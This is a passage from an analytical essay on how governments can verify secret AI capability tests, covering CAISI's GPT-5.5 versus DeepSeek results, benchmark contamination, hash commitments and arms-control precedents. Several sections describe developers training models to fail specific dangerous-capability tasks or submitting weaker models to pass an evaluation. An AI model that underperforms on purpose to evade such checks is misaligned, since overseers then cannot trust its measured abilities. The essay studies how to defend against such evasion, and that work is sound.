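The math test is too easy to show even a very large difference in ability between the two models. DeepSeek missed about two of the 55 problems, so no model could have beaten it by more than four percentage points. CAISI's overall ratings, which come from its statistical model of item difficulty, are 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek. On that scale, a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5. DeepSeek's odds on the math problems were about 24 to 1, so a model that much stronger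 should have odds of about 300 to 1, or a score of 99.7% compared with DeepSeek's 96%.

The two software tests are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek grows from 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified to 34 on the non-public PortBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the PortBench gap. In July, CAISI published standard errors of 2.6 points for GPT-5.5's score and 5.4 for DeepSeek's, so the gap is nearly six times its standard error. DeepSeek may have trained on SWE-bench problems or similar ones, and so may the American developers, because the problems had been public for well over a year.

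However, the biggest gap in the table, 39 points, is on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. This doesn't fit a simple pattern of DeepSeek doing well on public tests and badly on hidden ones, although DeepSeek may have trained only for the public tests that customers care about. DeepSeek's 32% is also less certain than the other scores, because CAISI tested it on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the results for the rest.

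GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern of scores as DeepSeek. The two are within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified and tied on the hacking puzzles, and DeepSeek is three points ahead on PortBench. So the pattern doesn't need an explanation specific to China. Cheaper models may be good at short, well-defined problems and weaker at long tasks, or developers in both countries may have trained their cheaper models heavily on material like the public tests. CAISI's scores are consistent with either explanation.

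The test could also favor American models without anyone intending it to. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. If one model writes twice as much reasoning before each action as another, it gets roughly half as many actions for the same budget. Prompts can also affect scores. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, it ran the math benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. Using Z.ai's prompt is a sign of good faith, but the difference in scores shows how easily an evaluator could underrate a foreign model by accident.

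GPT-5.4 mini's low scores are evidence against a strong national bias, though they don't rule out a bias toward the largest American models. Most of the gap is probably real, but nobody outside CAISI can tell how much of the part from PortBench is real.

### CAISI's replies to its critics

A skeptic can object that American models do best on a test that only the US government can run. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek models included a promise that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI".

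CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. This answers the charge that it ran 30 tests and kept the nine that suited it. But its report cites no earlier publication that readers could use to confirm this commitment. One of its charts also shows only the benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged, next to the ones DeepSeek had chosen for itself. The full table corrects the impression this chart gives, but many readers will have seen only the chart.

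CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out mistakes in how it had set up the model. This is good evidence that the model was working properly on single questions. It is weaker evidence for PortBench, where the model has to use software tools over many steps, because a fault in the connection between the model and those tools wouldn't affect its score on a multiple-choice exam.

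The objection applies to only part of the evaluation. The ARC Prize Foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run the public hacking puzzles. Reproducing GPT-5.5's score on those puzzles is harder. CAISI said in July that it had tested GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off to reduce refusals, which ordinary customers can't do.

PortBench became more important in July because the assessment of GLM-5.2 has no ARC-AGI-2 score. That left PortBench as its only non-public test of general ability. CAISI relied on it to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

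In May, CAISI promised to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The July report added only the scoring rule, which is the "maximum percentage of hidden test cases" that the translated program passes. If that means the best of several attempts, a reader would need to know how many attempts each model had.

The published error margins do reveal something about the test's size. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.438 can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.438\times0.562}\approx0.496$. If CAISI calculated DeepSeek's standard error of 0.054 in the usual way, the number of tasks is at most

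$$\left(\frac{0.496}{0.054}\right)^2\approx84.$$

CAISI could have published that number itself without helping anyone to cheat.

### Had American developers seen the questions?

American companies' servers had processed the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chollet and colleagues say the tasks "have been exposed to commercial APIs", and they thank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI for working with them to verify models in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation requires zero data retention, and there is no public evidence that any of the companies kept the tasks. DeepSeek may have received them too, since the foundation has tested its models.

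PortBench has a similar weakness. Only the American models received its tasks through cloud APIs, so any leak would have favored the Americans.

A leak would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Suppose GPT-5.5 was really no better than DeepSeek at ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI had trained it to solve every leaked task. To raise its score from 46% to 79%, the leaked share $f$ would have to satisfy

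$$0.46+f(1-0.46)=0.79,\qquad f\approx61\%.$$

The figure for PortBench is also about 61%. Accidental leakage on that scale seems unlikely, though a smaller leak could have widened a real gap.

Outsiders can partly check the ARC-AGI-2 result because ARC Prize also published a comparable set of tasks. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people to match the difficulty of its public, semi-private and private sets. It expects scores on the sets to differ by less than one percentage point if nobody has trained to the test. When it verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to three points between the public and semi-private scores.

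Three points is a strict limit for sets of 120 tasks. If the two sets were simple random samples, the difference in scores for a model that solved 79% of such tasks would have a standard error of about 5.3 points. A model that hadn't been trained on either set would then exceed that limit by chance more than half the time. Careful matching should reduce this variation, but a small difference still wouldn't rule out that the developer had trained on both sets.

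### Do other measurements agree?

Other measurements also show a substantial gap but differ on its trend. CAISI's chart shows the US pulling further ahead, while The Decoder pointed out that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag from Epoch AI, a nongovernmental research organization. That estimate covers only hacking and compares a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with the best closed models.

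*China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict an eight-month lag. On the three math tests in CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by an average of only two points. A government can make a rival look close or distant by choosing easy or hard tests, without falsifying any scores.

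### The FrontierMath dispute

An undisclosed arrangement can damage trust in a test even if nobody cheats. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's financial support around the same time.

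In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a 50-problem set whose solutions Epoch AI was arranging to hold back. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said its contract had prevented it from telling them earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

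Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This result didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given the December model more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only gross cheating. If a model solves about 25% of both the 250 exposed problems and the 50 held back, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of

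$$\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times\left(\frac1{250}+\frac1{50}\right)}\approx6.7\text{ points}.$$

OpenAI's model could therefore have scored 10 points higher on the exposed problems by luck. A larger holdout would have helped, but Epoch AI could have avoided much of the dispute by saying from the start who had paid for the problems and who could read them. CAISI could make a similar disclosure for PortBench by listing the organizations that wrote, ran or received its tasks.

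### The unpublished US framework

The secrecy of the US framework for testing advanced models is harder to justify, because it covers the rules as well as the questions. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September, before the government withheld the 30 more records described earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the pages blacked out. The first page showed little except that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were included in the conversation.

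Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that keeping the criteria secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The government has a reason to hide an exact threshold, because a developer could train a model to meet it, but that reason doesn't apply to rules about who runs a test, how a company can appeal, or what happens after a failure.

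The secrecy also weakens American claims about foreign models. If CAISI reported that a Chinese model was dangerous, China couldn't check whether the US would have treated an American model with the same score any differently.

### Describing a test without publishing it

The easiest remedy is to publish everything about a test except the items. For PortBench, this would include the number of tasks, the programming languages, the source of the programs, the number of attempts and how CAISI wrote the hidden checks. Readers could then judge whether the test measures general programming skill or familiarity with a few American projects.

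Describing a secret test helps developers prepare for it. If CAISI named the programming languages in PortBench, DeepSeek could train its model to translate between them. That would do little harm if the training made the model better at translating programs in general, since that is what PortBench measures. But if the test were for a dangerous ability, a developer could use a similar description to train its model to fail that type of task.

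Outsiders also can't check whether a description of the test is accurate, because they can't see the hidden items. Publishing a matched public set, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, lets them run comparable items themselves. But the testing state then has to write twice as many items, and for weapons questions even the public half might be too dangerous to release.

### Committing to a test in advance

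A testing state can prove that it didn't change a test after seeing the results, without showing anyone the items beforehand. It publishes a hash of the test, in a procedure called a commitment:

1. The testing state puts the items, answer keys, grading program, prompts and list of models into one file, $T$.
2. It generates a long random number, $r$, and keeps it secret.
3. It calculates $h=H(r,T)$ and publishes $h$ somewhere that records the date.
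4. It runs the test and publishes the scores, along with a second hash that covers the models' answers.
5. When it retires the items, it publishes $r$, $T$ and the answers. Anyone can recalculate both hashes and see whether they match.

The random number stops people from testing guesses about the file's contents. Without it, a developer that had stolen a copy of the file could confirm that it was the real test by hashing it. With a 256-bit random number, the developer would also have to guess which of $2^{256}$ possible values was used.

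If CAISI had published such a hash before April, readers would not have to take its word that it settled on the benchmarks in advance. Once it released the file, Chinese evaluators could download DeepSeek V4 Pro again and repeat the test. They might not be able to retest GPT-5.5, because OpenAI could have withdrawn it by then, but the hash of the answers would at least let them regrade what it had written.

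A commitment shows that a test is unchanged, but not that it is fair. A dishonest state could also publish hashes for 20 different tests, run them all, and reveal only the one that most favors its own model. Suppose its model and the rival's are equally good, and each solves about half of the items in every 100-item test. If their results vary independently, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the largest lead for the state's model across 20 tests averages about 13 points. To prevent this, the state would have to announce how many tests it was committing to and eventually reveal all of them.

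The delay is a more practical problem. If the state uses the items for two years, nobody can check the first result until two years later, when the model is obsolete and governments have acted on the score. The state can also never publish an item that contains dangerous knowledge.

### Releasing a random sample

Revealing part of a test gives other governments something to check immediately. Before the test, the testing state hashes each item separately, with its own random number, and publishes the whole list of hashes. Afterward it reveals a few items and their random numbers, and anyone can confirm that the matching hashes were on the list.

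The testing state mustn't choose the sample, or it will pick its best items. The two states can choose it together. Each secretly picks a large number and publishes a hash of that number combined with some random digits. Then both reveal their numbers, and a public program uses the sum to select the items. Neither state can adjust its number after seeing the other's. A state that sees the other's number first could still refuse to reveal its own if it disliked the result, so both states would need to agree in advance to treat a refusal as a failed check.

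Suppose the test has 200 items, 20 of which are unfair, and the states open 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one unfair item is

$$1-\binom{180}{20}\Big/\binom{200}{20}\approx89\%.$$

The testing state would lose a tenth of its items, which may be acceptable for ordinary programming tasks. But readers would have to recognize the unfair item. They could easily spot a broken answer key but might miss a slight preference for American software.

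Twenty items are also too few to verify the overall score. For a model that solves 44% of the items, the 95% margin of error with 20 items is about 22 percentage points.

### Questions from both sides

Each state could write half of the items. Suppose that GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 34 points on the American half, as it does on PortBench, but trails by 2 points on a Chinese half. Let $D$ be its true lead and $b$ the advantage a model gets from taking its own country's questions. If that advantage is the same for both countries,

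$$D+b=34,\qquad D-b=-2,$$

so $D=16$ and $b=18$. About half of the original gap would then have come from the choice of questions. If the advantages aren't equal, the true lead could be anywhere between −2 and 34 points, but even that range would tell both governments more than the American score alone.

The arrangement works less well when a state wants its own model to score low. Under an agreement that limits models' hacking ability, China could contribute tasks no model can solve, making its own models look harmless on the Chinese half of the test. The US could do the same for its models. Each side would then trust only the half it had written, though they could agree to discard any item that every model fails. The items each side contributed would also reveal something about what it fears and knows.

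### Outside auditors

An auditor could read the whole test and tell the public whether it was fair. At the ARC Prize Foundation, three outside academics from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia University review the scoring methods and data security, but they don't check individual results.

A second government can provide a stronger check because it has its own experts and tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, using short tasks and simulated networks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, they included the public ExploitBench, so other evaluators could repeat part of the work once Moonshot released the weights.

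Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%, were unnamed. This makes it harder for others to repeat the comparison, and naming the models would have revealed no test items.

Britain is also a close American ally, so its agreement would persuade France more than China. China would probably want an auditor from a country that depends on neither side, and would need to trust the auditor to keep secrets from both. Singapore's AI safety institute, which took part in the Gemini pilot, is a possible candidate. However, every auditor is another person who has seen the test items, and a small country may struggle to resist pressure from a large one.

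### When announcing the test works better

A state may sometimes get more compliance by announcing what it will test. The economist Edward Lazear analyzed this choice in "Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test" (2006), using the example of police on a road.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long and the police can watch 20 miles of it. The fine for speeding on a watched mile is $200. If the police hide, the expected fine for speeding is $40 per mile. A driver who gains $30 per mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, and one who gains $50 will speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, both drivers will slow down on the 20 watched miles and speed on the other 80.

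More generally, suppose the police watch $m$ of $N$ miles, the fine is $L$, and the driver gains $g$ per mile. Hidden police deter the driver everywhere if

$$g<\frac{m}{N}L,$$

and nowhere otherwise. Announced police deter the driver on $m$ miles as long as $g<L$. If a share $s$ of drivers are cautious enough for hidden police to deter them, secrecy produces obedience on an average of $sN$ miles and an announcement produces it on $m$. In the example, announcing is better if fewer than 20% of drivers gain only $30.

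Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. A student who finds learning easy will study the whole subject for an unpredictable exam, while one who finds it very hard may give up. Telling the struggling student what will be on the exam gets them to learn at least that part.

Suppose an AI agreement bans 20 dangerous abilities and evaluators can test for only four each year. If most developers are weakly tempted to cheat, keeping the four secret may deter them from developing any of the 20. If the temptation is strong and the penalties are small, secrecy may deter nobody, and it would be better to announce the four most dangerous abilities and test for those every year. Other governments could then also see what the test was meant to cover.

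The comparison fails if the testing state announces the exact test items. A driver who slows down in front of a police car really does drive slowly there, but a model trained to fail those specific hacking tasks may be as good at hacking as before. The testing state can therefore announce that the subject is attacks on water systems, but it has to hide which pumps the model will be asked to attack.

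## What happens when a state is accused on evidence it cannot examine?

Governments often rely on secret intelligence when they accuse each other of breaking weapons agreements. If the accuser publishes the evidence, the accused state may find the spy who supplied it or stop using the radio link that was intercepted. If the accuser withholds the evidence, the accused state can deny the accusation, and other governments must decide whom to trust. They learn little from a denial, because a guilty state would issue one as readily as an innocent state.

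### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about a violation but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international organization can help if it can analyze the intelligence and act on it without passing it on.

Suppose it is worth $b$ to a state to persuade an international body that its rival is cheating. The state's source is worth $v$, and there is a chance $\ell$ that sharing the evidence will expose the source. The state shares when

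$$b>\ell v.$$

Suppose the accusing state gains $b = 4$ from sharing its evidence and loses $v = 10$ if its source is exposed (both numbers are invented). The state won't publish the evidence, because it would almost certainly lose the source. It also won't give the evidence to a body that leaks 60% of what it receives, because the expected loss of 6 exceeds the gain of 4. If the body leaks only 20%, the expected loss falls to 2 and the state shares the evidence.

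To test the argument, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science teaching materials, they found that once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities around the world. The first finding is easier to believe than the second, because the IAEA gained other tools in the 1990s, such as environmental sampling, that could also have discouraged secret facilities. These effects are hard to separate because at most a few dozen countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons.

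Secrecy also creates problems for the organization. According to PoliSciData's summary, it gives states that supply intelligence subtle leverage and conflicts with the organization's commitment to openness. A Russian representative worried that intelligence services might use the IAEA to check information from their own agents (Iran quoted the speech in a statement reproduced by Iran Watch). In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

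A state may also keep quiet about a violation for reasons other than protecting its sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In 2005, the IAEA learned of documents, videos and engineering drawings that seemed to describe nuclear weapons research in Iran. They covered a uranium-processing project called "green salt", tests of high explosives, and work to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. According to Common Dreams (2008), most were electronic files that US intelligence had acquired in 2004, allegedly from an Iranian researcher's stolen laptop. The IAEA called them the "alleged studies".

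Iran agreed in 2007 to assess the documents once it had access to them. Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008) records that the IAEA presented material to Iran between February and May 2008, but that Iran's ambassador complained the agency had shown only 86 pages and wasn't allowed to hand any over. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names of people, places and organizations but called the documents forgeries.

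The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was unhappy with the restrictions. In June 2008 he told the IAEA Board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and wasn't authorized to give Iran copies (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). He thought it would help to release the documents that wouldn't spread weapons knowledge, including those that supposedly linked the three projects. In September he publicly asked the governments that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. He also said Iran had to explain which parts were true.

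The missing links mattered because a country could have an innocent reason for working on uranium salts, explosives or missiles separately. In a later report, the IAEA (2011) acknowledged that in May 2008 it couldn't show Iran how the uranium project connected to the missile work. It had since seen documents that connected the two.

The US may have been protecting a specific person. Common Dreams, citing an anonymous source, reported that the US had withheld one letter because the handwriting could expose the writer. If so, releasing a copy would have been dangerous even with every name blacked out.

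Iran set out its side in the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). It asked how the agency could pursue allegations without providing original documents and then expect Iran to prove its innocence. It also pointed out that in 2009 the IAEA had said it couldn't confirm the documents' authenticity. By Iran's account, the agency agreed in December 2012 to "deliver" relevant documents where appropriate, then proposed in May 2013 that they be "shared with or delivered to" Iran. The new wording would have let the agency show Iran a document without giving it a copy. The two sides held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing on a procedure.

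In 2011 the IAEA judged its information about Iran "overall, credible" because the evidence fitted together. It had questioned the state that supplied the documents about that state's forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten states had provided other information, including travel, purchasing and financial records, and the agency had interviewed people involved in the activities. Iran could do none of this checking itself and had to rely on an agency it accused of following American instructions.

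In 2015, as world powers concluded a nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA was finally able to check some of the documents' claims inside the country. The documents named workshops that had supposedly made model parts for the missile project. Iran showed the inspectors videos of three and invited them to visit the two that were still operating. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) confirmed that the workshops and their capabilities matched the documents' descriptions.

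How much this match proves depends on who might have forged the documents. Suppose that before the visits there was a 50% chance that they were genuine, and that genuine documents would match the workshops 95% of the time. If a forger without inside knowledge would get the workshops right 5% of the time, the match raises the chance to 95%. But a foreign intelligence service could have built a forgery around real workshops. If that kind of forgery would match 60% of the time, the chance rises only to

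$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.6}\approx61\%.$$

Other parts of the case weakened or stayed the same. The IAEA had received no new information since 2011 in three of its twelve areas of concern: Iran's purchases, its preparations for a nuclear test, and the warhead's firing system. It had downgraded one indicator of work on a neutron source. It also corrected the site of a large explosives experiment from the region of Marivan to a location called "Marivan". Iran said it had offered early in the talks to take inspectors to the Marivan site and that the agency had declined.

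The IAEA's request to visit Iran's Parchin military base had the same drawback as its requests in North Korea in 1992–93, because the host learned from it where to clean up. Information from member states indicated that Iran had installed a large explosives chamber in a building there in 2000. After the agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed Iran altering the building's walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, found no chamber when he entered the building in September 2015. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed no trace of them. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

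The agency judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. It also found that Iran had modeled such a device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. According to the passages quoted in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the activities hadn't gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, and the agency had no credible signs of them after 2009.

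Each side could quote the parts of the IAEA's report that supported its position. The Iranian news agency Tasnim opened *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran's Nuclear Program* by saying that the IAEA had no credible indications of suspicious work. Iran was still objecting to the evidence in 2024, when it told the IAEA that claims about undeclared sites lacked authentic documents, according to the state news agency IRNA (2024).

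### Russia and the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the US and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014, the US publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises the US Congress, noted that the US gave no details of the missile and no evidence with the accusation. The Obama administration had first briefed Congress about its concerns in late 2011.

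Russia denied the charge. It also argued that American armed drones, the target missiles used in missile defense tests, and a launcher the US had installed on land in Europe all broke the treaty, as The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains. Meetings between the two governments settled neither side's complaints, according to *United States Alleges Russia Continues to Violate INF Treaty* (2017). The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check the claims on site.

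The US told Russia more than it told the public. By 2017, the State Department was saying it had privately given Russia the names of companies that made the missile and the coordinates of tests. Russia maintained that this wasn't enough to identify a violation. Other governments couldn't judge that reply without knowing what the US had handed over.

On November 29, 2017, an American official finally identified the missile as the Novator 9M729, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. Russia's foreign ministry again said that it was complying with the treaty and condemned American ultimatums and pressure. But naming the missile narrowed the dispute, because Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed and from then on argued about its range.

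A year later, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each set of tests could look legal to an observer who didn't know that both used the same missile.

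This helps explain why the US had been so reluctant to give details. To prove its case, it had to show that it could track the flights and match the missiles, and Russia would then know what to disguise next time.

In January 2019, Russia put a 9M729 launch container and launcher on display for journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. American officials stayed away. A display like this can't settle the question of range, because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its container.

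The allies moved gradually toward accusing Russia. NATO said in December 2017 that the missile raised serious concerns. In July 2018, it said that without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was the most plausible explanation. Coats then went to Brussels to brief NATO defense and intelligence officials, according to Space Daily's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. On December 4, the alliance's foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation. By then, the Dutch government had told its parliament that it could confirm the missile program from its own information.

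Better evidence may not have been all that persuaded the allies. President Trump had announced in October that the US would leave the treaty, which gave them a strong political reason to present a united front. But the Dutch statement is better evidence than the NATO declaration, because it didn't depend only on an American briefing. By late 2017 the US had at least told the allies the missile's name, so their own intelligence services could look for it.

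The US formally left the treaty in August 2019. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) notes that the US compliance report that month added more background on the violation, but by then it was too late to affect the treaty's survival.

### Iraq in 2003

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence to the UN Security Council to show that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played recordings of intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs, and described what defectors and other informants had said. The US accepted some risk to its sources, because playing the recordings let Iraq learn which conversations the US could hear. Iraq said that it had no banned weapons and rejected the presentation.

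UN inspectors were in Iraq and could check some of the claims. On February 14, Hans Blix, who now led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the council that the truck movements in one set of photographs could just as easily have been routine. On March 7, ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for anything but rockets. The US had said they were for enriching uranium.

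The IAEA also had papers, which Powell hadn't used, that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within about a month of receiving them, the agency compared their "form, format, contents and signature" with other correspondence and concluded that they were fabricated, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). The article, which is critical of the IAEA, argues that the agency should have been as suspicious of the Iranian documents, some of which lacked the expected security markings.

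Nobody at the UN could check Powell's most striking claim in the same way. He said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited four human sources. The main one was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers hadn't questioned him about his story themselves, and he later admitted making it up. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled another of the four a fabricator.

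Four sources are much more convincing than one only if they are independent. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent reports raise the chance to $16/17$, or 94%. If all four repeat the same story, they count as one and the chance is only 67%. A listener who can't examine the sources can't tell which figure is right. The same uncertainty applies to the IAEA's "more than ten" states in the Iranian case, although the agency described its sources as independent and had questioned at least one supplier about where its material came from.

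The US and its allies invaded on March 20. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Inspectors had shown that the Niger papers were forged within weeks of receiving them, but Curveball's story was not discredited until after the invasion. The inspectors' refutations didn't stop the war, so a good procedure for checking evidence is of limited use if the accuser has decided to act anyway.

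### Four ways to test secret evidence

The simplest compromise is to give the accused a summary. The IAEA gave Iran something between a summary and the evidence itself by showing it pages but not letting it keep them. It is hard to choose how much detail to include. A state told only that it tested a banned missile can respond only with a general denial, but the date and coordinates of the test may reveal which satellite detected it. The accuser also writes the summary, and may leave out whatever weakens its case without meaning to mislead.

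National courts sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the accused. Britain introduced this system in 1997 for people the government wanted to deport on national security grounds. After seeing the evidence, the advocate can't discuss the case with the accused without the tribunal's permission. For example, an advocate who reads that the accused attended a meeting on a certain day can't ask the accused where they were that day without that permission.

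In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government lifted some of the orders instead of disclosing more. That result is reasonable in a court, where the government can drop a weak case, but a state that accuses another can drop its formal complaint and still impose sanctions or leave the treaty.

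It would also be hard to find an advocate both states trusted. The accuser would want to vet anyone who saw its intelligence, and the accused would suspect anyone who passed. No international judge could order the accuser to disclose more. An expert from a neutral country might be acceptable to both, but would then know secrets that several intelligence services would like to have.

Inspectors, unlike advocates, can look for new evidence. The IAEA said in a 2009 statement that it vets outside information, compares it with other sources and its own findings, and shares it with the country concerned where possible. It admitted that it has limited means to verify such information independently. Inspectors also need access, and the host can change a site a great deal while they wait, as happened at Parchin over three and a half years. The accused state may also fear that inspectors will leak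 its secrets. Iran complained in 2013 that a private American research group was publishing analyses of confidential IAEA reports almost as soon as the agency issued them.

Finally, the accuser can show the evidence to other governments and ask them to vouch for it. This reveals less than publication and may be enough to persuade an alliance, but the accuser chooses what those governments see. Allies may also have relied on the same bad source, as some did over Iraq, or may not want to contradict a powerful friend. Russia was never likely to accept NATO's word. A state with its own satellites and no alliance with either side would be more convincing, but briefing it would be riskier for the accuser.

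### A forbidden score on a secret test

Suppose the US and China agree that no model may solve more than half of a certain class of hacking exercises. The US runs a secret test of 100 such exercises on a Chinese model and reports that it solved 58. China asks to see the test, and the US refuses because Chinese developers could train their next model to fail those exercises.

The result could easily be wrong. If the model really solves 47 items but the grading program wrongly passes a fifth of its failures, the reported score will be about

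$$47+0.2\times53\approx58.$$

China can't find a grading error without the model's answers and the grading rule. A published hash of the test would prove that the US hadn't changed the test afterward, but it wouldn't reveal a faulty grader.

Luck could also explain the score. A model that solves exactly half of such tasks on average, and so complies, has about a 7% chance of solving at least 58 out of 100. If the US tests 20 such models, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will score that high. The US will naturally accuse only that model's developer.

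The US could brief allies or let a cleared expert from a third country read the test items. But China has a better option than Russia or Iran had, which is to have evaluators run the same weights on questions that nobody has used before. This is possible because the accusation is about what the model can do and, unlike a past missile flight, the model still exists to be tested again.

The two states could ask experts from a third country to write 400 new tasks of the same kind and agree beforehand to confirm the violation only if the model solves at least 217. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would reach that number about 5% of the time, and one with a 58% chance would reach it about 94% of the time. The new result should not be averaged with the first score, because that would bring back the bias from accusing whichever model happened to score highest.

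More importantly, the experts can give China the tasks, answer keys and full records once the new test is over, because they wrote its 400 tasks for this one dispute. China can then look for grading mistakes. At the invented rate used earlier, $1,200 and eight hours per task, the set would cost $480,000 and take 3,200 hours to write. That is small compared with the harm of a broken agreement. The US keeps its original test secret and uses it only to justify asking for a new one, much as the IAEA used the Iranian documents to find workshops it could visit.

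The experts need their own grading program. If they use the American one, with its 20% error, the model that actually solves 47% of the tasks will again appear to solve about 58%, and the larger test will wrongly confirm the violation about 92% of the time. They also need to know how the US got its score. If the US allowed fifty attempts at each task, a retest with only ten could wrongly clear the model. The US can disclose the number of attempts without much harm. If its score depended on secret tools or extra training, the US has to lend them to the experts or accept a weaker test.

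Retesting works best for an open-weight model. The US, China and any third country can compare hashes to check that they have the same file, and China can't alter the copies that others have already downloaded. Governments that don't trust the chosen experts can write their own tasks and run them.

Accusing the developer of a closed model also warns it. Before the retest, the developer could train the model to fail hacking tasks in general, or submit a weaker model under the same name. A high score would still be strong evidence of a violation if the grading is sound, because a model can't solve 58% of new tasks by luck. But a low score could mean either that the first test was wrong or that the developer had changed the model. To rule out a change, the two sides would need a hash of the weights, or a sealed copy, recorded before the accusation. This would work only if the developer could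 not have trained the model to fail before then.

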